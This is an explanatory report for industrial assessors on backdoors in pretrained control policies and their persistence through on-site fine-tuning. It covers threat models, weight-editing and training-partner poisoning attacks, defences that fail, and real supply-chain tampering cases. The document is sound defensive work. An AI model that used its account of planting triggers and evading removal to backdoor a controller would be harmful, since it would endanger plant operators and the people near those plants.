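# Vendor-pretrained control policies and backdoors that survive on-site fine-tuning

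## What a vendor-pretrained controller is and what a backdoor in it means

A vendor-pretrained controller is industrial control software that a supplier trains on recorded data or in a simulator before delivering it to the customer. Its core is a policy, a trained function (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into control actions. The customer, who might run a chemical plant or a line of robots, then fine-tunes the policy, which means training it further on local data to suit the local equipment. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has placed in the policy and that appears only when a chosen input pattern is present. The customer rarely sees how the vendor trained the policy, so it matters whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor.

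### The control loop and the layers around it

An industrial controller works in a loop. A sensor measures some quantity, the controller compares the measurement with the value the operators want (the setpoint), and an actuator, typically a valve or a motor, acts on the difference. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle starts again. Most loops use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, a study of backdoors in simple controllers, give its rule, which in words is:

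output = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of error

The error is the measurement minus the setpoint, and engineers tune the three gains Kp, Ki and Kd. An inspector can read and judge those three numbers, but cannot do the same for a neural network such as the robot model OpenVLA-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

A hypothetical tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres, and its controller should hold the level at 2 m, or 4,000 litres. Liquid leaves at a steady 10 litres a second, and an inflow valve can admit 0 to 20 litres a second. The controller reads three sensors, which measure level, inflow and outflow. In normal operation the valve admits 10 litres a second and the level stays constant. If the valve opens fully, the tank gains 10 litres a second and the level rises 5 mm a second. If the valve shuts, the level falls at the same rate and the tank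 is empty in 400 seconds.

In a real plant, a distributed control system (DCS) runs hundreds of such loops. Many plants also run advanced process control (APC) software above the DCS, such as Siemens' *SIMATIC APC*, to adjust the setpoints of several loops together. A learned policy usually works at this upper level. Imubit, an American vendor, describes its AI as adjusting setpoints in real time from streaming plant data. In the tank example, the policy would set the level for the PID loop to hold, such as 2.0 m or 2.1 m, and the PID loop would move the valve.

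Some policies set valve positions directly instead of sending setpoints to a PID loop. Engineers can restrict the range of setpoints a PID loop accepts, but a backdoor in a policy that controls the valves directly could command any position the surrounding limits allow.

Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that trips the process when a limit is passed, whatever the controller does. The *2025 Semi-annual report* (2025) of SUPCON, a Chinese automation firm, lists emergency shutdown, fire and gas detection, burner management and pressure protection among the uses of such systems. On the tank, the system closes the inflow when the level reaches 3 m. With the valve stuck fully open, the level rises from 2 m to 3 m in 200 seconds. The trip guards only that limit, so a policy that drained the tank or held it at 2.9 m for a week would never set it off.

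### From training to updates

A supplied controller goes through training, delivery, fine-tuning, commissioning and updates, and at each stage someone can change it or check it.

Vendors train these policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions in a simulator, and the algorithm learns which ones worked from a scoring rule called the reward. The other method trains the policy on recorded operating data. Neither produces a finished product. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, observe that a policy trained in a simulator can rarely move to a physical system without fine-tuning, because the simulator's model, noise and disturbances all differ from reality. One of their controllers swung up a pendulum successfully in simulation but broke the plastic wheels of the laboratory cart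 in about two seconds. They also note that industry is often reluctant to deploy controllers straight from reinforcement learning.

A vendor may deliver a controller as a file of network weights, a box with the software installed, or a subscription. Subscriptions deserve attention because the vendor delivers repeatedly rather than once. 顾 (2026) writes in *拆解工业AI落地的三个关键命题*, a Hangzhou news report on SUPCON, that all 27 companies of the Hubei Xingfa chemical group have switched to subscribing to their industrial software, and that the selling point is an AI service that keeps evolving.

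On-site fine-tuning comes next, on the operator's logs or on the running plant. Engineers then commission the controller, checking it and gradually handing over control. The best-described example is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, with a controller from the automation company Yokogawa. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, engineers first reviewed the policy's behaviour against plant data. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted into the DCS. The company then let it act directly, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active.

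Operators can't reliably spot a backdoor by watching for strange valve movements, because these are also normal in a good learned controller. ENEOS staff told Yokogawa, in *"A world's first" is now routine*, that during the first 35 days of direct control operators kept phoning to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves were harmless, and the operators learned to trust them.

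Updates continue for as long as the controller runs. In its press release on the ENEOS plant, Yokogawa (2023) presented it as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's later customer story, a new version of the model, which Yokogawa had changed using ENEOS's data, started up in April 2022 after the shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model would still have worked and the new one was better. The second is the safer basis for an assessor's planning, because in it the vendor replaced the policy on a live plant within months of first use.

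### Backdoor, trigger, target action and success rate

The trigger is the input pattern that activates a backdoor, and the target action is what the attacker wants the policy to do in response. On the tank, the trigger would be a particular pattern in the three readings, and the target action might be to hold the inflow valve fully open. Clean performance is how well the policy does its job when no trigger is present. A competent attacker avoids degrading it, because a controller that cannot hold 2 m fails its acceptance test and never enters service. Persistence is how well the backdoor still works after the operator trains the policy further.

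Controllers without neural networks can also contain backdoors. Burbano and colleagues put them into PID controllers and another classical design by corrupting the recorded data engineers use to calculate the gains. The resulting cruise controller kept a safe distance in ordinary traffic but crashed when a nearby car drove in a certain way. The attack changed only a few numbers. But small controllers are easier to inspect, which Burbano and colleagues list among the attacker's difficulties.

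Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate (ASR), and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot motion. Their formula is:

ASR = (1 − attacked success with trigger ÷ clean success with trigger) × (attacked success without trigger ÷ clean success without trigger), with a ceiling of 100%

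The robot succeeds when it completes its task. The attacked model contains the backdoor, and the clean model has not been tampered with. On one set of simulated tasks, the attacked model succeeded 2.0% of the time with the trigger in view and 95.6% without it, while the clean model succeeded 96.2% and 96.9% of the time. The first bracket is therefore 0.979 and the second 0.987, and multiplying them gives an ASR of 96.6%.

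The formula includes the clean model's figures because a strange object on the table might make any robot fail. If the clean model also fails when the trigger is present, the first bracket shrinks and the attack scores lower. An ASR is hard to interpret without a matched clean control, which is an untampered model that has had the same training and is tested with the same trigger. The formula counts failed tasks, so a robot that freezes scores the same as one that carries out the target action.

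Burbano and colleagues report that the backdoor caused a crash in 100% of adaptive cruise control cases. In lane keeping, their headline figure of 62% is the portion of the car that ended up in the opposing lane. Both figures were 0% without the backdoor. They are not directly comparable with each other or with the 96.6% figure, which is a drop in task success.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

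A threat model describes an attacker's powers. The one that fits a supplied controller comes from Zhou and colleagues. The attacker fully controls the model's parameters before distribution, but afterward cannot alter the model or see or change the operator's fine-tuning data. The operator suspects nothing and trains on clean data, which contains no triggers or malicious actions.

For the attack to succeed under these rules, three conditions must hold:

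- On ordinary inputs the tampered policy behaves almost exactly like an untampered one.
- On inputs that contain the trigger it produces the target action.
- It still does so after the operator's fine-tuning, although that training contained no example of the trigger.

The third condition is the hardest for the attacker to meet. An attacker who could also interfere with the operator's training would not have to meet it, and Zhou and colleagues criticize an earlier attack, BadVLA, for assuming that kind of influence.

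"No access afterwards" applies only to the software. The trigger still has to reach the policy through its ordinary inputs. In the vehicle experiments, it came from another car's driving or from patches on the road. On the tank, it would have to arrive through the level, inflow and outflow readings, which are the policy's only inputs. Either somebody must disturb the process or the sensors, or the attacker must have picked a pattern that the plant will eventually produce by itself. An assessor can identify the routes a trigger could take by listing the policy's inputs and who could influence each.

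The attacker may be someone other than the vendor, since others handle the weights or training data before delivery. In Burbano and colleagues' work, for example, the attacker compromises data-logging hardware or an outside data supplier and has no direct access to the controller. The threat model excludes an intruder who can rewrite the policy on the plant's own network, because that intruder doesn't need a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

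### Learned controllers in industry, 2025 and 2026

How much this matters in practice depends on which controllers plants use. Some learned controllers are trained from scratch for each site, on the site's own data or in a simulator of it. Others are pretrained on data from elsewhere and then adapted to the site. The question of whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning fully applies only to the pretrained ones.

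The ENEOS controller is site-trained. Yokogawa and ENEOS built a simulator of the actual column from plant data and trained a reinforcement-learning policy on it. The policy directly sets two valves that operators had been adjusting by hand about every 15 minutes, because neither PID nor APC had managed the job. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover in early 2022, and the companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa described this as the first formal adoption anywhere of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Control Global reports that by 2026 the policy had been running for more than four years. The policy was not transferred from another plant, but the vendor's tools produced it, so tampering on the vendor's side could in principle have reached ENEOS.

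Imubit's product does not belong with the pretrained controllers, although its chief executive, Cohen, describes it in the vocabulary of large language models in *Introducing the Imubit Foundation Process Model*. Each model learns from years of one plant's own process data and remains an asset of that plant. The company sells to refineries and to chemical, cement and mining operations. Reinforcement learning on top of the model makes closed-loop decisions, either above the existing APC or directly on the DCS. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar design, in which reinforcement learning works on a neural model of the controlled plant and engineers regularly refresh that model. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) documents a learned controller that is further from routine use, on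 the energy system of a research factory. The researchers expect more technical, organizational and economic problems in production plants.

Process plants mostly train their own control policies because instruments differ from plant to plant. *Causally-Guided Pairwise Transformer* (2025) notes that many general-purpose models of industrial processes have a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so even a minor change in the sensors can force complete retraining. A policy for the three-sensor tank would not work on a tank with four sensors unless it was designed to handle the difference.

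SUPCON is the main exception in these industries. Its Time-series Pre-trained Transformer (TPT) is pretrained on a large body of industrial data, which for the second version exceeds 10 trillion data points, according to a company figure reported by DIGITIMES. SUPCON reports applications in chlor-alkali, thermal power and petrochemical plants, and says the model's outputs include control strategies. TPT can also work with a plant's existing control system. However, much of the named work doesn't involve directly controlling equipment. In 顾's examples, one refinery used TPT in a pilot to simulate and improve a heat-exchanger network, and a power project used it for scheduling.

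Hubei Xingrui, a Xingfa subsidiary, went much further. It runs SUPCON's "autonomous operating plant", in which TPT and the control system form a closed loop from detecting a problem to acting on it. Headcount reportedly fell from 260 to 80. The same account credits the system with 80% fewer accidents, but this figure favors the vendor and comes with no method, and a plant with 80 people also has fewer people watching the process. SUPCON's product description does not say whether a customer retrains the model's weights on site or only feeds it local data. A buyer should ask, because feeding the model local data without changing its weights would leave any backdoor intact.

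Robotics is the other field where pretrained policies are the norm. Zhou and colleagues list RT-2, Octo, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and the π series as models that developers pretrain on large datasets and users then fine-tune for their own tasks. Robot arms of the same model are nearly identical, so a shared policy makes more sense for them than for distillation columns. However, the successes that Zhou and colleagues cite are in household manipulation and indoor navigation, and their own physical tests used one arm at a table. It is unclear how many of these models are used on production lines.

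For process plants a rough estimate is possible, from one company:

- TPT brought in RMB 116.62 million of SUPCON's RMB 3.83 billion revenue in the first half of 2025, by Quartr's *SUPCON Technology (688777) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025). That is 3%.
- Industrial AI as a whole, a wider category, made RMB 183.85 million of RMB 1.51 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 12%, according to Quartr's *SUPCON Technology (688777) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).
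- In October 2026 SUPCON's chairman still described the industrial AI business as being in commercial roll-out, as 第一财经's *中控技术：将继续推进TPT大模型在各行业的场景落地* (2026) reported.
- In November the founder spoke of hundreds of TPT projects, if DoNews' *中控褚健：工业AI进入规模化应用窗口期*, a machine-written news flash, has it right.

SUPCON had more than 37,000 customers in mid-2025. Even if each of those hundreds of projects belonged to a different customer, they would cover less than 3% of them, and the model controls equipment in only an unknown fraction of the projects. Pretrained-and-adapted control is therefore in use and growing in process plants, but still uncommon. For an operator with a site-trained controller, the vendor's tools and updates are a bigger concern than backdoors that persist through fine-tuning.

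Researchers built the backdoored controllers in this literature themselves, rather than finding them in working plants. Zhou and colleagues worked in simulators and on a laboratory arm, and Burbano and colleagues studied vehicle control in simulation and in physical experiments. The lack of examples from working plants offers little reassurance, because a backdoor that preserves clean performance gives an operator no reason to look for it, and few plants use learned controllers yet.

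## Listing who could have altered the controller before it arrived

Zhou and colleagues assume one attacker, who controls the policy completely before delivery and loses all access afterwards. In an actual purchase, several firms and many of their employees could fit that description, and some people who handle the policy keep their access for years. An assessor therefore needs a list of these parties. For each one, it matters what the party can change, whether it acts before or after on-site fine-tuning, how much it knows about the plant, and whether it could later make the trigger appear, since a backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the policy.

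### The parties, from first training run to daily operation

The developer of the base model comes first, choosing the training data, the reward and the network. The developer may rent computers from a cloud company or hire a contractor to run the training, whose staff can then access the data and the saved weights. Training also depends on third-party software, mainly a simulator of the process and libraries that implement the learning algorithm. If the developer publishes the model, it passes through a public repository such as Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload models.

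An automation vendor then builds the policy into a product. An integrator, the firm that assembles and configures the equipment at the customer's site, connects the product to the plant's sensors and valves. A commissioning engineer checks it and hands control to the operator, whose staff run it every day. A remote-maintenance provider may later log in to install updates or diagnose faults.

| Party | What it can change | Before or after on-site fine-tuning | Knowledge of the plant | Could it cause the trigger later? |
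|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Training data, reward, network, weights | Before | Little; knows the type of plant | Only if plants of that type produce the pattern by themselves |
| Cloud company or training contractor | The training run, its data, the saved weights | Before; also during, if the operator fine-tunes on the same service | Little, unless the operator uploads plant data | Unlikely |
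| Supplier of simulator or training library | The code that generates or processes training experience | Before; also during, if the operator fine-tunes with the same code | Little for a general library, a lot for a simulator of this plant | Unlikely |
| Public model repository, or someone who uploads to it | The finished file | Before | None | Unlikely |
| Automation vendor | Weights, surrounding software, limits, updates | Both | Good, often including the plant's data | Yes, if it also supplies sensors or the control system, or can log in |
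| Integrator | Configuration, sensor connections, limits; sometimes runs the fine-tuning | Both | Detailed | Yes, through the equipment it configures |
| Commissioning engineer | Anything on the site's control computers, including which file is loaded | Mostly after | Detailed, first-hand | Yes, while on site |
| Remote-maintenance provider | Whatever its connection reaches: updates, settings, possibly weights | After | Good, with live readings | Yes, at a time it chooses |
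| Operator's own staff | Fine-tuning data, settings, the installed file | Both | The best of anyone | Yes, through ordinary operation |

One firm often fills several of these roles. Yokogawa helped build the simulator for the ENEOS column, supplied the controller, and changed the model after a shutdown. SUPCON develops its own base model and sells the control system that works with it. The assessor should therefore write company names beside the roles, and add a person's name where that person alone can replace the policy file.

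People at the start of the chain have the most freedom to shape the policy, but those at the end know the plant best and have the most access to its readings. The developer of a base model can train almost any behaviour into it but has never seen the tank from the earlier example and cannot open the valve that drains it. A shift operator can open that valve whenever the job calls for it but probably couldn't build a backdoor. A backdoor planted early is therefore most useful to someone with a role at both ends, or with a partner at the other end. The partner needs no technical skill. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fox in the Henhouse* that once a backdoor is in place, any opponent who knows of it can exploit it. Finding the same company both early and late on an assessor's list is a reason to look harder at how it controls its own staff. It isn't evidence against the company,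 since large vendors will appear at both ends of most lists for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Parties who act after fine-tuning

Anyone who can change the file after on-site fine-tuning doesn't need a backdoor that survives training, because no further training will disturb it. Instead of adding a backdoor, they might widen the limits on what the policy may command.

Suppose the tank's operator fine-tunes the policy in March and the vendor installs a new version in April. If the vendor built the new version from its own copy of the model, the March training doesn't protect against anything in it, and the operator would have to fine-tune and test again. A similar problem arises if the integrator does the fine-tuning for the operator. The integrator then chooses the data, runs the job and delivers the result, though the operator may think of the training as its own safeguard.

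The operator can easily check for changes made after fine-tuning by recording a cryptographic hash of the approved policy and comparing it with the file's current hash before every restart. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if anybody alters even a single weight. This check detects a later substitution but not a backdoor that was already in the file when the operator recorded the hash.

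### Altering a finished policy without its training data

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the training run to plant a backdoor in a reinforcement learning model. It identifies three other points where an attacker could get in: when a developer obtains a pretrained model, when it picks software components, and when somebody packages the finished model for distribution. Most earlier research made the narrower assumption that the attacker controlled the training run, which would limit the suspects to the developer and its contractors.

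Researchers built two attacks that together cover all three points at which someone could have altered the controller. The first hides in the training code, so a policy picks up the backdoor again even if the user retrains it from scratch. The second, InfrectroRL, changes the weights of a trained policy. It uses no training, validation or test data, and takes minutes on a GPU where earlier attacks took hours or days. Someone who re-uploads a popular model under a similar name could use InfrectroRL, and so could an employee with brief access to a vendor's release files.

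InfrectroRL reserves a narrow path through the network for the backdoor. On ordinary inputs the path stays inactive, and the policy behaves like the original with a few neurons removed. The trigger activates the path, which overrides the other outputs. For a small network with one hidden layer, Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance the policy can lose on clean inputs. The limit is lower if the neurons used for the path contributed little to the original policy, and a smaller loss is harder for a buyer to notice.

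The tests used six Atari games. The researchers defined attack success rate as the share of actions, in episodes with the trigger, that matched the attacker's target action. It was 99.25% in Pong, 99.86% in Breakout and 100% in the other four games. The trigger also cut the game score by 73% to 100%.

Clean performance held up less evenly. The altered policies matched the originals in three games, but kept only 94% of the score in Beam Rider, 87% in Seaquest and 85% in Q*bert. Someone who had the original policy would notice a 15% loss, but a customer who received only the altered copy would have nothing to compare it with and might assume the product was slightly worse than expected. This is a good reason to ask a vendor for test results on the exact file it released, together with the file's hash. Because InfrectroRL starts from a genuine policy, a hash obtained directly from the vendor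 would expose a copy that someone had altered in a repository, but not an alteration that a vendor's employee made before the company computed the hash.

Vyas and colleagues then tried two published defences for reinforcement-learning policies, BIRD and SHINE, which attempt to remove a backdoor through further training. They tested them on three games, against InfrectroRL and against TrojDRL, an older attack that plants its backdoor during training. The scores after each defence were:

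| Game | Defence | Score with the TrojDRL backdoor | Score with the InfrectroRL backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SHINE | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Pong | BIRD | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | SHINE | 330 | 5 |
| Breakout | BIRD | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | SHINE | 545 | 190 |
| Space Invaders | BIRD | 548 | 264 |

A Pong score runs from −21 to 21, so the defences restored nearly perfect play against the older attack but left the policy losing almost every point against the newer one. In Space Invaders, the policy recovered only part of its score, which is about 600 for an untampered policy. Vyas and colleagues blame the defences' reliance on searching the inputs for a trigger, and think examining neuron activity is more promising.

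These results support the claim that someone with access only to a finished policy file can insert a backdoor that works. They are much weaker evidence about industrial plants, because Vyas and colleagues tested no industrial task. An Atari policy receives thousands of pixels, among which a small trigger is easy to hide, and chooses from a handful of moves. The tank's policy receives three numbers, which filters in the control system may already have smoothed, and sets a continuous value. Vyas and colleagues expect the method to extend to other policy networks and mention shifted sensor readings in robotics as possible triggers, but they give no results for either. They also did not retrain the altered policies as an operator would, on clean data from a somewhat different environment. The two defences come closest to this, and they at least show that further training does not automatically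 remove this kind of backdoor.

### Backdoors from an untrusted training partner

Liu and colleagues assumed even less access. Developers of reinforcement-learning policies often download other people's policies to use as opponents or teammates when training their own. A plant might do something similar if it trained the tank's policy in a simulator where another firm's policy ran the pump downstream. In the SCAB attack, the downloaded policy is malicious. It never tampers with the trainee's weights, rewards or observations, and it makes only moves that the rules allow.

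The attack distorts what the trainee learns from experience. Occasionally the outside policy makes a short run of unremarkable moves, which serves as the trigger. If the trainee happens to respond with the target actions, the outside policy plays badly for a while and lets the trainee score. The trainee's own learning algorithm then reinforces that response, as it would any other rewarded behavior.

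The outside policy corrupted about 3% of the experience in the main experiments. The researchers tested all twelve combinations of three two-player games, two learning algorithms and two kinds of network, and measured how often a randomly timed trigger set off the full sequence of target actions. Their abstract gives a success rate above 90%, but only one combination reached that, at 91.3%. The median was about 51% and the lowest was 31.4%. The reported loss of more than 80% of the victim's score is also a best case, reached in only three combinations and only when triggers took up 30% of the playing time. When triggers took up 10%, the losses in those three ranged from 18% to 50%.

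Networks with a memory of past inputs reached between 39% and 91%, while those that saw only the last ten frames reached between 31% and 67%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the delay between the target action and its reward, which a network with memory can handle. Plants respond slowly, and a policy for a slow process may well need memory, so the higher range is probably the relevant one.

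The attack lowered clean performance in some settings. Pong policies scored 18.9 when trained with an honest partner and 15.3 when trained with the malicious partner at 3% corruption. At 1% and 2% corruption they still scored 18.8, but only about a third of triggers worked. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to recognize the attack from the training statistics, which vary from run to run. That seems right for a developer who trains one policy, but one who also trained a clean control, with a partner from a different source, might notice a gap as large as the one at 3%. The Pong results include such a control. The trigger did not harm the untampered policies, which scored slightly better against it because an opponent plays worse while performing the trigger.

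In a small fine-tuning experiment, the researchers also trained an infected policy for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents. The trigger success rate fell from 83.2% to 69.5%, but attacks still cut the victim's score by two-thirds, from 9.4 to 3.1. The experiment covered one game setting and one amount of training, so it did not test how the backdoor would fare under longer fine-tuning or fine-tuning on a changed task.

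SCAB does not apply in this form to most process-plant policies, because they train against a simulator with no second player. It is more relevant to cells where several robots work together, or to a policy trained alongside another company's controller. In those settings, an assessor can look for a practical weakness that Liu and colleagues admit. Their malicious partner has to track its rewards and switch between behaviours, which takes more than a plain neural network, so a downloaded training partner that comes with its own program code deserves inspection before anyone trains against it.

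### Cases from ordinary industrial software

Both attacks are laboratory demonstrations. Tampering by insiders and through suppliers has a longer record in conventional software, where known cases occurred at several points in the supply chain.

In 2014 attackers broke into the websites of at least three control-system vendors and replaced their software installers with infected ones. The installers carried a spying program called Havex, according to *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team. The campaign also used phishing emails and redirects to compromised websites, and its victims were mainly in Spain, the United States, France, Italy and Germany. Help Net Security's *Havex malware targets ICS/SCADA systems*, citing the security firm F-Secure, reported that two of the vendors made remote-management software and the third made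 industrial cameras. The infected installers also installed the genuine product, so customers had a working system and little reason to suspect a problem.

Havex collected information about connected control equipment. ICS-CERT found nothing in the versions it analysed that could change how that equipment ran, although the program sometimes crashed the software it was querying. The US government has since attributed the campaign to Russian state actors. The vendors were victims too, so a customer could be right to trust them and still receive a tampered file. ICS-CERT recommended that vendors digitally sign their software or publish hashes that customers could compare with their downloads. The same practice would work for policy weights.

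Attackers can also compromise the signing process itself. In June 2025, a software developer noticed odd connection attempts on its network and called in investigators. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a group known as BO Team had taken over nearly all of the developer's key systems, including its build system and signing server. Files signed there would have passed any customer's signature check.

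BO Team usually destroys data and boasts about it, but this time it quietly set up ways to return. Kaspersky ICS CERT infers that the group would probably have attacked the developer's customers next, and believes the defenders stopped it before it reached its objective. The report does not identify the developer as a maker of industrial software, but the case is still relevant to a supplied policy because a valid signature proves only that the file passed through the vendor's signing server.

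An insider already has access to the code. David Tinley, a contract worker at a Siemens site in Pennsylvania, wrote programs for the company and hid logic bombs in them from about 2014 to May 2016. A logic bomb is code that disrupts a program when some condition is met. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), the programs malfunctioned after a certain date, and Siemens, not knowing why, called Tinley in to repair them. He was sentenced to six months in prison and fined $7,500.

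Tinley, a contractor, planted logic bombs in spreadsheets that Siemens used to manage orders, according to a Law360 report cited by Kovacs in *Former Siemens Contractor Sentenced to Prison for Planting Logic Bombs*. Siemens found out because Tinley was out of town during one failure and gave its staff the password. A backdoor in a learned controller could also be triggered by a date, without anyone sending a signal into the plant. This works only if the policy's inputs let it track time, so an assessor should check whether they include a clock, a calendar or a counter of running hours, and why the policy needs it.

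A supplier may also alter a controller for commercial reasons, as the Polish train manufacturer Newag is alleged to have done. An independent workshop hired the security research group Dragon Sector when it could not get Newag's Impuls trains to run after servicing them. According to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*, the control system contained code that stopped a train if GPS showed it had spent a certain number of days at an independent repair centre. Railway Supply reported that the researchers announced in December 2023 that they had unlocked the trains after two months' work and were confident that Newag had acted deliberately.

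Newag denies writing the locking code. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate* reports the company's claims that other firms had maintained the trains for six years after delivery, that Newag had no physical access to them, and that it detected outside interference with the control software in 2022 and reported it to the authorities. Dragon Sector denies having altered the code. Establishing who wrote the locking code therefore requires knowing who handled the software over several years. A copy of the software as delivered, with a hash that both sides had recorded at the time, would have done much to settle the question. Operators of learned controllers can expect the same dispute if something goes wrong, and fine-tuning makes it harder to resolve because the operator will also have changed the weights.

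The last case involves NuGet, a public index from which programmers download ready-made components. In *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, Pandya (2025) found nine harmful packages that a single account had published in 2023 and 2024. Together they had 9,488 downloads. One of them, Sharp7Extend, had a name similar to that of a popular library for communicating with Siemens controllers, and it contained the complete genuine library as cover. Its write commands worked for the first 30 to 90 minutes. After that, about 80% of them silently failed, so a valve or setpoint might stay unchanged while the program continued as if it had changed.

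Siemens' *On the Malicious NuGet Packages Containing Logic Bombs* (2025) acknowledges the nine packages and dates the last update of Sharp7Extend to August 2024, so the package was available for about 15 months before it was exposed in November 2025. But from the moment of installation it also shut down the host program at random, which Pandya estimates would crash a typical manufacturing application within about 30 seconds. Engineers could mistake the crashes for a bad network connection, but they would know that something was wrong.

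None of these cases involved a learned controller. Customers who ran tampered software ran it as supplied, without any step comparable to fine-tuning, so the cases don't show whether a backdoor or sabotage would survive it. They establish that parties in the supply chain do get compromised or turn dishonest, and that acceptance tests can miss the tampering.

### The objection that attackers have easier routes

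A security manager could accept all of this and still give backdoored control policies low priority, because many of the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in plants, the small industrial computers that read sensors and drive valves and motors, are poorly protected. The joint US advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reports that attackers are searching for Siemens PLCs that can be reached from the internet and using AI-generated scripts to read and write their memory. Some devices still have their default passwords. CipherWatch's *Iranian-Affiliated Hackers Target US Water, Energy and Government Facilities via Internet-Exposed PLCs* (2026) describes another US advisory, issued in April 2026, about hackers who had been compromising exposed PLCs at water utilities, energy facilities and local government sites since at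 least March.

Such attacks are also getting cheaper. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt an existing attack from one model of WAGO PLC to another in hours, for hundreds of dollars. The attempt permanently disabled the device, which is a failure if the attacker wants control but close to a success if the aim is to stop a pump. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports further research suggesting the same trend.

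To use a backdoor in a pretrained policy, by comparison, an attacker must get into a supplier, and the product must reach a plant worth attacking. The backdoor then has to survive training that the attacker can't see, the trigger has to arrive through the plant's own sensors, and the target action must be able to do harm within the plant's limits. The attacker can't rehearse on the real site, and few plants use pretrained policies. Even if everything works, the safety instrumented system should still trip the process at its limits. The Siemens models under attack, however, include safety controllers, so an intruder there might disable the trip.

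For most plants in 2026, this objection is right about priorities. An operator with a PLC open to the internet should fix that exposure before commissioning a study of neural-network weights, and an attacker who wants to cause disruption next month will not start by tampering with a base model.

Attacking an exposed PLC and tampering with a pretrained policy suit different attackers, and closing one route leaves the other open. An exposed PLC is a defect at one site, and the site's owner can find it, patch it and take it off the internet. A tampered policy gets past those measures because the operator's own engineers install it inside the protected network. It also reaches every site that buys the product, and SUPCON's founder already speaks of hundreds of TPT projects. Some attackers are evidently willing to wait, since the advisory on Siemens PLCs assesses the current activity as preparation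 for later operations, and BO Team's behaviour at the software developer looked much the same.

A backdoor in the weights also leaves little for investigators to find. It adds no program to the plant's computers and needs no outside connection, and after an accident the logs would show the controller receiving readings and sending commands, as it always does. Pandya notes that some of the NuGet packages would not have activated until 2027 or 2028, when the developers who installed them would have moved to other projects or employers and an organization could hardly trace the failure to its source. A backdoor in the weights is even harder to trace, because an analyst can read the twenty or so malicious lines in a NuGet package but has no comparable way to read a neural network.

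A tampered file remains as evidence if the operator kept the copy that arrived. Wide distribution also gives more people a chance to test the product and find the backdoor. Each site trains its copy on its own data, so the attacker reaches many sites only if the backdoor survives many separate rounds of fine-tuning.

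## Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Many engineers would expect on-site fine-tuning to erase a backdoor, because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed this in simple networks, which lost much of what they had learned from one set of data after only a little training on another. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the loss would be mild, since a new skill requires many small changes to the weights and their effects on the old skill might mostly cancel out.

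A network learns two skills when training mixes the data for both. If it learns the first skill and then trains only on data for the second, training adjusts the weights to suit the new data and usually moves them away from the values the first skill needed. Any resulting loss of the first skill comes from this shift, not from a lack of room in the network.

The operator's clean data contain no examples of the backdoor, so the policy could forget it, as it could the first skill. But forgetting happens only if fine-tuning changes weights that the backdoor uses, and in a direction that weakens it. The arithmetic of a single training step shows when this happens.

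### What one training step does to a backdoor

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the policy's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient contains a slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Each training step moves every weight a little way down its slope, and the learning rate, h, sets how far.

On-site fine-tuning follows the gradient of the loss on clean data, g_c. The backdoor has a loss of its own, which measures how far the policy is from producing the target action when the trigger is present. This loss is low when the backdoor works well, and its gradient is g_b. Nobody at the plant can calculate g_b without knowing the trigger, but calculus still gives the approximate effect of one clean step:

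change in backdoor loss ≈ −h × (g_b · g_c)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used this formula to study language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, and Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied it to software-writing agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

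Take a policy with only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a backdoor gradient of (2, 1). Three different clean gradients give three different results:

| Clean gradient | Product | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.01 | Erodes it |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | Leaves it alone |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.03 | Strengthens it |

In the second row both weights moved, so a large change in a policy's weights does not prove that fine-tuning has weakened a backdoor.

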